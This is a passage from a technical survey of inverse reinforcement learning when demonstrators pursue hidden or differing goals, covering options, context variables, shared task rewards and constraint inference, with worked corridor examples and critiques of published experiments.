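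The switching probabilities give another check. If a context continues with probability $p$ at each step, it lasts $1/(1-p)$ steps on average, so 0.95 means 20 steps and 0.5 means two. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning found that mice with no need for water were more likely to leave the "exploring" context than to stay in it. The context therefore lasted less than two steps on average, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to explore a 127-node maze. It may instead group together irregular moves by mice that had no particular destination.

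Switches at the port or the home cage have an obvious explanation, but there is little evidence for switches scattered along straight passages, where both goals lead to the same action. The backward pass helps here, since a single odd step between two stretches of consistent behaviour usually gets the same label as the steps around it.

An analyst can start the fit with high probabilities of staying in the same context, as hierarchical inverse Q-learning does with values around 0.95, or add a penalty like PRISM's. A penalty can produce tidy segments even when the goals aren't real, and it can erase short but genuine goals, such as the mice's brief exploration after the rewarded spout changed. State-dependent switching is a better first remedy when the data include the places where switches are likely, because it allows quick changes there and discourages them elsewhere. If the segments are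 still short after that, the analyst should try fewer contexts.

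## Rewards for options

The switching models in the previous section treat each goal as if it would last forever. With options, the demonstrator can instead plan for what comes after the current option stops. To learn rewards for options, we have to infer which option was active at each step, when each option stopped, and what reward explains both the choice of options and the actions within them.

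### The likelihood with hidden options

Let $\mu(\omega\mid s)$ be the probability that the higher-level policy picks option $\omega$ in state $s$, let $\pi_\omega$ be that option's policy, and let $\beta_\omega(s)$ be its probability of stopping in state $s$. Hwang, Lee and Hwang (2019), in *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a demonstration together with its options and a yes-or-no record of when each one stopped. If nobody recorded the options or the stops, we add this up over every possibility. Leaving out the transition probabilities as before, the likelihood is

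$$L(\tau)=\sum_{\omega_0,\dots,\omega_n}\mu(\omega_0\mid s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Lambda_{\omega_{t-1}\omega_t}(s_t)\prod_{t=0}^{n}\pi_{\omega_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

$$\Lambda_{jk}(s)=\beta_j(s)\,\mu(k\mid s)+\big(1-\beta_j(s)\big)\mathbf 1[j=k]$$

The second line allows for two events. Either option $j$ stops and the higher-level policy picks $k$, or option $j$ carries on.

Suppose someone in the corridor starts in cell 2, steps left, and then steps right. The two options, "walk left" and "walk right", are equally likely at the start, and each steps in its own direction 90% of the time. Both stop in cell 1, where people pick "walk right" next 95% of the time. Choosing "walk left" and then "walk right" contributes 0.385 to the likelihood, choosing "walk right" twice contributes 0.043, and the other two sequences of options contribute almost nothing. The total is 0.430, so we can be 89% sure the person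 walked left on purpose and then chose to go right. For longer demonstrations, the forward pass from the previous section computes the same sum without listing every sequence.

This is a restricted form of the state-dependent switching in switching SWIRL. With four contexts, switching SWIRL has 12 free switching probabilities in each state. Four options have only seven, because the next choice doesn't depend on which option has just stopped. If the next choice should depend on that option, the state must include a progress bit.

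With only two options, the data can't fully determine the stopping rule, because an option that stops and immediately starts again looks the same as one that never stopped. For example, if both options stop with probability 0.2 and a coin toss decides what comes next, people switch with probability 0.1 in each direction. The switching probabilities are the same if "walk left" stops with probability 0.4, "walk right" stops with probability 0.133, and the next choice is "walk left" three times in four.

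The rewards enter through the policies. If option $\omega$ has reward $r_\omega$, the value of an action within it is

$$Q(s,\omega,a)=r_\omega(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\Big[\big(1-\beta_\omega(s')\big)Q(s',\omega)+\beta_\omega(s')V(s')\Big]$$

where $Q(s',\omega)$ is the value of carrying on with the option and $V(s')$ is the value of choosing afresh. The $V$ term lets the demonstrator look beyond the current option. In the corridor with the key and the door, someone in cell 2 reaches the key in one step and the door six steps later, for a value of $1+0.9^6\approx1.53$. About a third of that comes after the "fetch the key" option has ended.

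### A gate over pairs of rewards and policies

Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *OptionGAN*, simplify the problem by making every option stop after every step. A gate then looks at the current state and chooses a policy and a reward together:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_\omega\mu(\omega\mid s)\,\pi_\omega(a\mid s),\qquad R(s)=\sum_\omega\mu(\omega\mid s)\,r_\omega(s)$$

They train the rewards adversarially, following an earlier method called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A network called a discriminator learns to tell the demonstrators' behaviour from the agent's, and the agent learns to behave so that the discriminator can't. In OptionGAN, each option has its own discriminator, which sees only states and whose output serves as that option's reward. The discriminators and the gate minimise

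$$L=\sum_\omega\mu(\omega\mid s)\,L_\omega+L_{\text{reg}}$$

where $L_\omega$ is the classification loss of option $\omega$'s discriminator. The gate moves towards whichever discriminator does better than average in a given state, so it gradually settles on one option per state. Over 40 training runs and a million sampled states, every gate probability ended up within 0.1 of either 0 or 1. The penalties in $L_{\text{reg}}$ encourage the gate to use the options evenly across the data and encourage the rewards to differ.

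The main experiment pooled demonstrations from simulated robots in four strengths of gravity, from half to one and a half times the Earth's. The agent had to learn to move in normal gravity, which none of the demonstrations used. A one-legged hopper scored 2,775 with a single reward and 3,464 with four options, close to the demonstrators' 3,658. HalfCheetah, a running robot, improved from 1,296 to 2,219, well below the demonstrators' 4,157. When all the demonstrations came from the same gravity as the test, options helped HalfCheetah but made little consistent difference to the hopper or a third robot.

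These results show that options help an agent imitate a mixed group of demonstrators. They don't show that the rewards transfer, because the agent trained in normal gravity while the discriminators were still learning. No new agent was trained on the finished, frozen rewards. Once imitation is perfect, a discriminator of this kind can do no better than guess, so its reward is the same everywhere and can't guide a new agent. The reward also has only one level, unlike the policy, because the gate has no reward of its own.

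The gate also has no memory, so two people in cell 4 who want to reach opposite ends of the corridor would get the same option and the same reward. OptionGAN could partly separate the gravity settings, presumably because gravity affects a robot's speed and posture, but a hidden goal may not be detectable from the current state.

### Rewards that fit known options

Hwang and colleagues take the options as given, much as designers do when they draw up a MAXQ task graph, and their demonstrations record which option is active. Their method, like $\Sigma$-GIRL, relies on the fact that a small change to optimal behaviour shouldn't improve it. With options, the change can be to the actions or to the stopping rule. For the stopping rule, the condition is

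$$\sum_{s,\omega}d(s,\omega)\,\nabla\beta_\omega(s)\,\big[Q(s,\omega)-V(s)\big]=0$$

where $d(s,\omega)$ is the discounted frequency with which the demonstrator arrives in state $s$ with option $\omega$ running. If the stopping probability can vary separately in each state, this has a simple meaning. Wherever the demonstrator sometimes stops and sometimes carries on, both must be equally good.

The algorithm finds all the value functions that satisfy this condition and the matching one for actions, and converts them into rewards. Many rewards remain, so it selects a combination of them under which the return falls steeply when the demonstrator's policy changes. It doesn't need hand-designed reward features or repeated planning.

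In the first experiment, an agent crossed a grid of four rooms to reach a goal in the lower right. Hwang and colleagues used 50 demonstrations and options learned by another algorithm. An agent trained on the recovered reward learned faster than one trained on the true reward of −1 per step. They then moved the goal to random places within the same room and trained agents on a weighted sum of the old recovered reward and the new true reward. A weight of 0.8 on the recovered reward worked best, while a maximum-entropy reward from the original task didn't help.

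This is better evidence of a transferable reward than OptionGAN offers, because the researchers reused a finished reward in a changed task. But the agent still needed the true reward to learn where the new goal was. The recovered reward may have helped mainly by drawing the agent towards the right room.

The other experiment used a car too weak to drive straight up a hill. The researchers supplied one option for building up speed in the valley and another for driving to the top. With noise-free demonstrations, one round of planning on the recovered reward was enough to find the optimal policy. With noisy demonstrations, the reward still led to good driving, while a policy that copied the demonstrators got worse.

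In both experiments, Hwang and colleagues merged the options' rewards into a single reward before training the new agent, so that they could compare it with other methods. The hierarchy helped them infer the reward, but they didn't test whether keeping the rewards separate is useful.

### Adversarial IRL with learned options

A discriminator can leave a usable reward behind if it has the right form. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use

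$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f=r(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's current policy. When the agent matches the demonstrators, $D$ is one half everywhere, but $f$ is then the log probability of the demonstrators' actions and still contains information about the reward. The function $h$ absorbs the part of $f$ that reflects how good it is to be in each state. If the true reward depends only on the state and actions have deterministic outcomes, $r$ can recover it up to a constant, and the result should still work for a robot with a different body.

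Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, give each option its own discriminator of this form and learn the options' policies and stopping rules at the same time. The loss at each step also includes the loss at the next step, which uses the same option if it continues and a newly chosen option if it stops. The discriminators therefore take the stopping rule into account.

Their convergence analysis gives each option the reward

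$$r_\omega(s)=r^*(s)+c_\omega$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $c_\omega$ is a constant. In other words, every option has the same goal and the options are different ways of pursuing it. This fits a long task with one purpose, but not the ten people in the corridor.

Adding a constant to a single reward often doesn't change behaviour, but adding different constants to the rewards of different options can change which option looks best. With $\gamma=0.9$, an extra 0.1 per step adds up to 1 if the option runs forever, as much as a reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

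Venuto and colleagues trained policies in one environment and tested them in another. The last column gives the results for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Changed task | No options | Two options | Four options | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with longer legs | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Same robot with one leg shortened | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Grid with the safe crossing moved | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
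| Long-legged robot in a maze | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Long-legged robot pushing a block | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Options usually helped, especially when the robot had to do several things in order. But all these scores come from moving the finished policy to the new environment. The method is mainly meant to learn a reward that still works when the robot's body changes, and testing this would require freezing the reward and training a new policy on it with the longer legs. Without that test, the experiments are evidence that options help produce more robust policies, but they provide little evidence about the reward.

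### A code for the task and a code for each step

None of these methods separates differences between demonstrations from changes within a single demonstration. For example, in pooled recordings of a kitchen, one person might open the microwave and then move the kettle, while another might do the same things in the opposite order. Both people use the same skills, but for different tasks.

Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a task code $c$, which stays fixed throughout a demonstration, and an option code $z_t$, which can change at every step. The probability of an option and an action is

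$$\mu(z_t\mid s_t,z_{t-1},c)\;\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z_t,c)$$

There is no explicit stopping rule. The higher-level network sees the previous option and can choose it again.

To learn the reward, Chen and colleagues treat the previous option as part of the state and the new option as part of the action. Adversarial IRL then applies almost unchanged and produces a reward $r(s_t,z_{t-1},z_t,a_t\mid c)$. This reward is layered because it can score both the choice of option and the action. It could, for example, penalise someone for putting down the kettle halfway.

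A network could satisfy the imitation objective while ignoring the codes, so the method rewards the agent for behaving in ways that reveal them. One network, $q_\psi$, tries to guess the task code from the whole trajectory. Another, $q_\omega$, tries to guess each option from what has happened so far, including the action just taken. From step $t$ onwards, the agent maximises

$$\alpha_1\log q_\psi(c\mid\tau)+\sum_{i\ge t}\left[\alpha_2\log\frac{q_\omega(z_i\mid\text{history},c)}{\mu(z_i\mid s_i,z_{i-1},c)}+\alpha_3\big(f_i-\log \mu_i\pi_i\big)\right]$$

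In the last term, the imitation reward, $f_i$ is the discriminator's score and $\mu_i\pi_i$ is the probability of the chosen option and action. The middle term is positive when the action makes the option easier to guess than before. In the corridor, if "walk left" and "walk right" are equally likely and each steps in its own direction 90% of the time, this term averages 0.37. It averages zero if both options behave identically.

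*Directed-Info GAIL* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) had already used this kind of information to tie options to behaviour. Its method learned the higher-level policy first, then held it fixed while learning the options, whereas Chen and colleagues train both levels together.

Training alternates between two steps, as in EM. First, the guessing networks assign a task code and a sequence of options to each demonstration. The algorithm then treats these as labels while it updates the discriminator, the two policies and the guessing networks. The guessing networks learn from the agent's behaviour, where the codes are known because the agent used them. At the start of training, the agent behaves nothing like the demonstrators, so the networks' labels for the demonstrations are probably close to arbitrary. The proof that this procedure works assumes the networks give the right probabilities,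 so it doesn't rule out poor labels early in training.

Training five networks requires balancing their updates carefully. Chen and colleagues settled on an update ratio of 1 to 3 to 10 for the discriminator, the policies and the guessing networks.

They tested the method on four groups of tasks. HalfCheetah had to reach half its target speed, stop, and then reach the full speed. A two-legged walker had to reach speeds of 2, 0 and 4, and its mass varied between tasks. A four-legged robot had to travel along one axis and then the other to reach different goals. In the kitchen, a robot arm had to complete four subtasks in one of 24 orders, and people provided the demonstrations. The table gives the final scores averaged over five training runs. Option-GAIL is an earlier method that learns options by imitating the demonstrators' combinations of states, actions and options.

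| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker | Four-legged robot | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 377 | 400 | 1,593 | 400 |
| Full method | 293 | 358 | 1,531 | 353 |
| GAIL in place of adversarial IRL | 211 | 269 | 1,065 | 212 |
| No task code | 127 | 225 | 534 | 84 |
| Option-GAIL | −45 | 132 | 383 | 205 |
| Directed-Info GAIL | 57 | 225 | 328 | 132 |

Removing the task code lowered the scores most, by between 37% and 76%. Without the code, the method again faces the problem of pooled goals. The full method also beat three multi-task methods without options, by the widest margins on the four-legged robot and in the kitchen. Those methods differ from it in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the options.

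It is unclear how much the method learned without labels. Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as bare states and actions, but they also list the variable that identifies the task as part of the robot's state. Unlabelled demonstrations can't reveal which code belongs to which task. In the kitchen, swapping the codes for two equally common orders would fit the demonstrations just as well, so a robot that received the code for one order might carry out the other. The high test scores suggest that something in the training linked the codes to the tasks. (Inferring the code from a single new demonstration would avoid this difficulty.)

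In a further experiment, the method learned from demonstrations of a simulated point moving horizontally or vertically to 100 different goals. It found four options, one for each direction. Chen and colleagues then used these options as the starting point for an agent learning in two new layouts, where it received a reward only for reaching the goal. This agent learned much faster than agents that started from scratch.

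The skills transferred, but the new layouts had their own rewards. The paper's appendix describes a version of the learned reward that uses the same separation into $r$ and $h$ and should carry over to different dynamics. That reward depends on the option code, so a new agent would need the old options, or at least their meanings, to use it. The published tests show that this is a good way to learn policies for many tasks, but they leave the learned reward largely untested.

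### When people choose the options

Another way to deal with hidden options is to have the demonstrators reveal them. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) collected demonstrations of a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of two boats. Players controlled their boats by pressing keys for seven ready-made options: attack, flank, avoid, retreat, guard, tag and do nothing. Each option continued until the player pressed a different key, so the key presses recorded which option the player chose and when it ended.

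A network trained on 50 games to copy the players' choices of options won 99 of 100 games against a standard computer opponent. A network of the same size, trained on the same games to copy the low-level steering, won only two. The comparison shows that strategy is much easier to learn from a few decisions than from thousands of small movements, although the first network also had controllers that the researchers had written by hand.

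SPLASH learns its reward by comparing games. It runs the copied policy with different amounts of random noise, assumes less noise means better play, and fits a reward that gives higher totals to the games assumed to be better. It discards a pair of games if the game score or the result contradicts the assumed ranking. Further terms make the reward at the end of a won game higher than at the start of any game, and the reward at the end of a lost game lower than at the start of any game. They also keep the reward from jumping between neighbouring moments.

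The resulting reward followed the true score much more closely than the reward from D-REX, the method it builds on, even for games better than those used in training. But the training pairs were chosen with the help of the score, so this result partly tests whether the reward reproduces information it was given. That makes it weaker evidence of what the players valued.

The reward is also a single function of the state. The options shape the copied policy, but the reward compares guarding with attacking only by the states they lead to. Crowley and colleagues didn't train a policy on this reward. In three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, the copied policy won one, lost one and drew one. The researchers take these results as evidence that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for real tasks, but the boats never used the reward, so the games show only that the policy works outside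 the simulator.

### How options collapse

Fitting the demonstrations well doesn't guarantee meaningful options. Suppose people in the corridor step right 70% of the time, independently at every step. One model has a single option that steps right with probability 0.7. Another has two options, one that always steps left and one that always steps right, and its higher-level policy chooses again at every step, picking "right" 70% of the time. Both models give every demonstration exactly the same likelihood, but neither has meaningful options, because the first uses one option for all the behavior and each option in the second just repeats a single action.

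Collapse to one option usually shows in the average probability the gate gives each option. In one OptionGAN experiment with four options, these averages were 0, 0, 0.62 and 0.38, so two options had disappeared. When Henderson and colleagues penalised uneven use more heavily, the averages were between 0.21 and 0.27, but the agent learned more slowly. Losing an option is therefore not always a failure, as the task may not need it. Equal averages don't prove that the options are useful, because several options can be used equally and still do the same thing. A better check is to put the agent in the same state, force it to use each option in turn, and see whether its behaviour changes.

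*Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022), an earlier study by the same group, warns that Option-GAIL can degenerate into a single policy because nothing ties its options to behaviour. Removing the option-guessing term from the study's own method lowered the hopper's score from 3,502 to 1,841. We would expect this drop if the options had collapsed, but the published comparison gives only scores, so the drop could have another cause.

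Measuring how long options last shows whether the policy has collapsed to switching options at every step. Counting actual changes of option is safer than relying on the stopping probability, because an option can stop and then be picked again. For example, if an option stops at half of the steps but the higher-level policy picks it again 80% of the time, another option replaces it only once in ten steps on average.

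The information term in Chen and colleagues' method can encourage this kind of collapse, though it discourages the other. If two options each continue with probability 0.95, learning which one is active can add at most 0.20 per step to the term on average. If the higher-level policy instead picks between them at random at every step, the limit rises to 0.69. The imitation reward has to counteract this, so $\alpha_2$ shouldn't be too large. The four directional options in their point experiment lasted for whole stretches of a route, which suggests that the two terms were well balanced in that experiment.

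### Options that people abandon

Frequent switching can also be sensible. Suppose someone in the corridor would be happy with either end and sets off to the left, but a gust of wind blows them to cell 6. The right end is now one step away and the left end is five, so they turn around. A model whose options stop only at the ends has to treat that turn as a mistake.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much reward an agent loses by always finishing each option it starts. In their grid example, every step gives a reward of −1. An agent that plans to finish each option, and does so, takes 12 steps on average. If it keeps the same higher-level policy but chooses an option again at every step, it takes 11. If it also learns a policy designed for choosing at every step, it takes 8. They prove that in a two-level hierarchy,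 choosing again at every step can't make such an agent worse off if its higher-level policy was optimal for finishing each option. This can fail in deeper hierarchies because the subtasks may have different rewards.

Their paper concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, but it suggests a problem for IRL. The best policy in their example takes eight steps, but it would take 14 if the agent had to finish every option. A learner that wrongly assumed a demonstrator had to finish every option would calculate that this policy takes 14 steps and that a 12-step alternative is better. The demonstrator's policy would then seem suboptimal under the true reward, and the learner might settle on a different reward to explain the behaviour.

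Methods that allow a new choice at every step, such as OptionGAN and Chen and colleagues' method, can represent this behaviour. A learned stopping rule can too, if it lets options stop in the middle of the corridor. Hwang and colleagues' condition on stopping would then imply that giving up and carrying on are equally good in any state where people sometimes give up, which is wrong if they gave up by mistake.

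A deliberate change of plan is also useful evidence. With $\gamma=0.9$, the person in cell 6 gives up the left end only if the right end is worth at least $0.9^4\approx0.66$ times as much to them. If they had stayed on course, we would have learned that the right end was worth less than that, or that they tend to finish what they start.

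## Sharing what is learned across goals

Sorting demonstrations by goal leaves less data for each goal. If 40 people pursue 20 goals, each goal's reward is learned from about two demonstrations, which give little information about places those two people never went. But the goals usually have something in common. The model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, for example, gave every trip its own destination but used the same road preferences for all of them. A method can learn the common part from all 40 demonstrations and use each goal's two demonstrations only to learn what is particular to that goal. However, someone has to decide in advance what form the common part takes, and a new goal may not fit it.

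### A reward with an adjustable context

Suppose people in a long corridor each walk to a different target cell. The rule "reward closeness to the target" is the same for everyone, and only the target differs. Anyone who knows the rule can infer a new person's target from a single walk.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduces PEMIRL, a method that learns such a rule from unlabelled demonstrations. PEMIRL represents the context as a short vector, $m$, which stays fixed throughout a demonstration. An inference network $q(m\mid\tau)$ estimates $m$ from a whole demonstration $\tau$, and the reward $f(s,a,m)$ and the policy $\pi(a\mid s,m)$ both take $m$ as an input. For a new goal, the method infers $m$ from one demonstration, holds it fixed, and trains an agent on the resulting reward.

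The training objective has two terms:

$$\max_{f,q}\; -\mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(\tau\mid m)\,\|\,p_f(\tau\mid m)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{m,\;\tau\sim p_f(\tau\mid m)}\big[\log q(m\mid\tau)\big]$$

Here $p_E$ is the demonstrators' distribution over trajectories and $p_f$ is the distribution that the learned reward predicts. The KL divergence is zero only when the two match, so the first term encourages good imitation in every context. PEMIRL optimizes this term with adversarial IRL, separating the reward into $r$ and $h$ as Fu, Luo and Levine did.

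The second term discourages the reward from ignoring $m$, much as the guessing networks in the previous section kept the task and option codes in use. It stands in for the mutual information between context and trajectory, which measures how much the behaviour reveals about the context:

$$I(m;\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(m\mid\tau)-\log p(m)\big]$$

With two equally common contexts, "wants left" and "wants right", a reward that ignores the context produces walks that are no help in guessing it. The best guess then gives each context probability one half, and the second term is $\log\tfrac12=-0.69$. If each context leads to its own end, the guess is always right and the term rises to zero. The difference, 0.69, is the mutual information between context and walk in this second case. The term favours distinct behaviour even where real demonstrators differ only slightly, so it needs a modest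 weight. Yu and colleagues multiply it by 0.1.

The method does not take the frequency of each context as an input. It draws a demonstration at random, infers its context, and runs the policy with that context, so the contexts used in training gradually come to resemble those in the data.

PEMIRL passed a test that was not run on most of the option methods in the previous section. The researchers inferred a reward from one demonstration, then used that fixed reward to train a new agent in a changed environment. In one simulation, a point had to reach a target after a barrier moved to the other side of the maze. In the other, a four-legged robot had to walk in the demonstrated direction after two of its legs were shortened and disabled.

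| What the agent used in the changed environment | Maze, barrier moved | Robot, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL's old policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy, adversarial IRL reward without a context | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy, reward from an imitation method with a context | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| New policy, PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

This is good evidence that the reward captured the goal and not only the route. In the unchanged environments, PEMIRL imitated about as well as two methods that learn no reusable reward, so its benefit appears when the environment changes. The robot had only two goals, forward and backward, and both were in the training data. The maze had 100 goals for training and others for testing, so only the maze shows that the reward adapts to a new goal as well as to a new environment.

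Removing the information term lowered the maze score from −14.1 to −39.2. The complete method scored −9.0 in the main test of the same maze, so the two experiments presumably used different settings. Changing the number of context dimensions had much less effect. The researchers put the true number at three, but one dimension scored slightly better than three, and five scored slightly worse.

This approach assumes that new goals come from the same distribution as the training goals. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends it to large crowds, where each agent responds to the distribution of all the others, and keeps the same assumption. The output doesn't show when the assumption fails. If everyone in the training data walked to one cell and stopped, and a new person patrols the corridor, the inference network still returns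 some context, and the reward will probably send an agent to a cell where the patroller spent time. A simple check is to run the policy with the inferred context and see whether it reproduces the demonstration.

Studies of ordinary reinforcement learning suggest that the problem is common. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) reports that methods with a learned context often perform poorly on tasks outside the training distribution. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately tests new goals in the three quadrants used for training and goals in a fourth quadrant left out of training, and finds that standard methods overfit when there are few training goals. PEMIRL's maze test covers only the easier case, in which new goals come from the same regions as the training goals.

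### A shared task and personal styles

Sometimes everyone wants the same result and people differ only in how they like to get it. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, give the example of tennis players who all want to win but play in different styles. They write the reward for style $i$ as

$$R_i(s,a)=R_0(s,a)+\alpha_i\,\tilde R_i(s,a)$$

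where $R_0$ is the shared task reward, $\tilde R_i$ is the style reward, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight chosen in advance. Each style has its own adversarial discriminator and policy, but every discriminator also updates $R_0$.

Imitating the players well isn't enough to determine how much of a reward comes from the task and how much from personal style. Suppose two players value a shot at 12 and 8. The shot might be worth 10 towards winning, with the players' tastes adding +2 and −2, or it might be worth nothing towards winning, with tastes accounting for the full 12 and 8. The method penalises the size of the style reward $\tilde R_i$, which favours the first explanation. This amounts to assuming that people care more about the task than about their style.

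In simulation, the shared reward correlated closely with the true task reward, at 0.998 in a pole-balancing task with 20 styles and 0.943 in a one-legged hopper task with two. A single adversarial IRL reward fitted to the pooled demonstrations reached only 0.51 and 0.89. The evidence for the style rewards is weaker. In the pole task, their average correlation with the true styles was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for rewards fitted to each style separately, and the difference is significant at the 5% level only in a one-tailed test. The researchers had also generated the demonstrations by adding a style reward to a task reward, so the data had exactly the form that the method assumes.

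They then asked ten people to guide a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. The learned task reward averaged 1.48 on recordings of successful returns and 1.28 on the same recordings edited to make the return fail. This comparison is a useful check because nobody had specified a true reward for the task, but it used only nine recordings.

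The analyst has to sort the demonstrations by style before using the method. The method also can't distinguish a shared goal from a shared habit. If every player in the data likes topspin, the penalty moves that preference into the task reward, and a robot trained on that reward will use topspin whether or not it helps. Adding a player with a new style is fairly easy, because the task reward still applies and only the style needs fitting. It is much harder to add a player with a different task, such as keeping the rally going as long as possible, because their style reward would have to cancel the shared task reward, which the penalty discourages.

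*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method that tries to model each new demonstrator's behavior as a mixture of known styles. On three simulated tasks, its policies earned 14% to 80% more reward than the best alternative. Using mixtures reduces the number of demonstrations needed when a new style blends known ones, but it can't produce a movement that none of the known styles contains.

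The shared part can also be a preference that holds across different tasks, such as moving at a moderate speed. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) found that a preference learned from one task could guide the agent trained alongside it but could not train a new agent, even on the same task. A learner that sees only one task cannot separate the preference from the task itself, so adding demonstrations of different goals can help more than adding demonstrations of the same goal.

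### Shared rules and individual preferences

Drivers with different tastes still obey the same traffic laws. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore combine the mixture model for whole demonstrations with a set $C$ of states that are forbidden to everyone:

$$P(\tau\mid C,k)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{Z_k(C)}\exp\Big(\sum_t r_k(s_t,a_t)\Big) & \text{if }\tau\text{ avoids }C\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

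EM computes responsibilities and refits each context's reward as before. It then forbids the unvisited state whose prohibition would make the demonstrations most probable, and repeats this until the improvement falls below a threshold.

Forbidding an unvisited state can never lower the likelihood, because it removes other trajectories from $Z_k$ without affecting the demonstrated ones. Only the threshold stops the method from forbidding every unvisited state. Suppose there are four equally good routes and no demonstration uses the one through cell X. Forbidding X raises the probability of each remaining route from 1/4 to 1/3, which improves the log-likelihood by 0.29 per demonstration. This exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the method forbids X.

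That could be a mistake. If X were open, two people would both avoid it by chance 56% of the time, and 20 people would all do so only 0.3% of the time. But the threshold applies to the average improvement per demonstration, which is 0.29 in both cases, so it does not distinguish weak evidence from strong.

The published tests show this error. The researchers pooled ten demonstrations from someone who likes grass with ten from someone who likes rocks, on a small grid where water was off limits. The method recovered both preferences and correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also wrongly marked several ordinary cells that neither person had visited.

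On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error in the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume everyone has the same goal. The researchers' own comparison suggests that most of this advantage comes from something other than the separate preferences. Across 50 datasets, the error was 0.0267 with one context and 0.0233 with two, a difference far smaller than the variation between datasets.

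Learning separate preferences for each group should matter more when the groups' routes differ more. If one group never goes near the river because it has no reason to, and another has good reason to cross it but always walks round, only the second group's behaviour is good evidence of a rule against crossing. Pooling the groups' demonstrations helps here because a state must look forbidden given everyone's goals.

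Someone with a new goal may walk through a cell that the method has wrongly forbidden. The walk then has zero probability in every context, so the responsibilities become zero divided by zero. This failure is easier to notice than the one that occurs when a robot plans with the learned rules, because the robot never uses the cell. The method also can't represent rules that people occasionally break, such as speed limits.

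### Filling in places a person never visited

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each person a distinct reward and share information through their policies. They choose a reference action $a_0$ and describe person $i$'s policy by logits, the log odds of each other action against the reference. The assumption is that everyone's logits are combinations of the same $k$ components:

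$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0\mid s)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

Everyone shares the components $\phi_j$, and the loading $W_{ij}$ measures how strongly $\phi_j$ influences person $i$. A table of the logits with one row per person has rank at most $k$, so this is a low-rank model.

With one component, every row is a multiple of every other. Suppose Ann and Ben can step left or right in cells 3 and 5 of the corridor, and Ben has never been in cell 5. Left is the reference action.

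| | Cell 3 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 (right 88% of the time) | 1 (right 73%) |
| Ben | 1 (right 73%) | ? |

Ben's logit in cell 3 is half of Ann's, so it must also be half of hers in cell 5. That makes it 0.5, so we predict that Ben will step right there 62% of the time. More data about Ben in cell 3 would make this prediction more precise, even though he hasn't visited cell 5.

This depends on cell 3 being informative. If Ann and Ben were both indifferent there, with logits of 0, the table would have rank one whatever number filled the empty space. Visits to a shared state help only if they reveal how the people's loadings compare. With several components, the people who visit each state must together reveal all $k$ components, and each person must visit states that together reveal all of that person's loadings.

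Tran and colleagues turn this into a coverage condition. Let $\Delta$ be a possible error in the table of logits and $d_{i,s}$ the share of the data that shows person $i$ in state $s$. The coverage coefficient is

$$c_0=\min_{\Delta}\frac{\sum_{i,s}d_{i,s}\,\lVert\Delta_{i,s}\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,s}\lVert\Delta_{i,s}\rVert^2}$$

where the minimum covers the nonzero errors that the fitting procedure could plausibly make. These are errors in which the part that breaks the low-rank pattern is at most three times as large as the part that fits it. If $c_0$ is positive, every plausible error shows up somewhere in the data. The bound on the error in the logits then shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}/c_0$, where $n$ is the number of observed decisions.

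The theorem's condition is too strict to cover Ben, even though simple arithmetic gives his missing logit exactly. A person's share of a single component is their squared loading divided by the sum of everyone's squared loadings. By the definition of $c_0$, a person with an unvisited state must have a share below 0.1, and Ben's is $1^2/(2^2+1^2)=0.2$. In the paper's own two-person example, the person with the unvisited state is indifferent everywhere, so the missing logit is zero.

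With $k$ components, people's shares add up to $k$. If everyone has at least one unvisited state, the theorem therefore applies only when there are more than ten times as many people as components. The main experiments use five or eight people and four components, so their success is evidence that the method can work even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Logits describe a policy, and many rewards lead to the same policy. Tran and colleagues select one by requiring that, in every state,

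$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r_i(s,a)=g(s)$$

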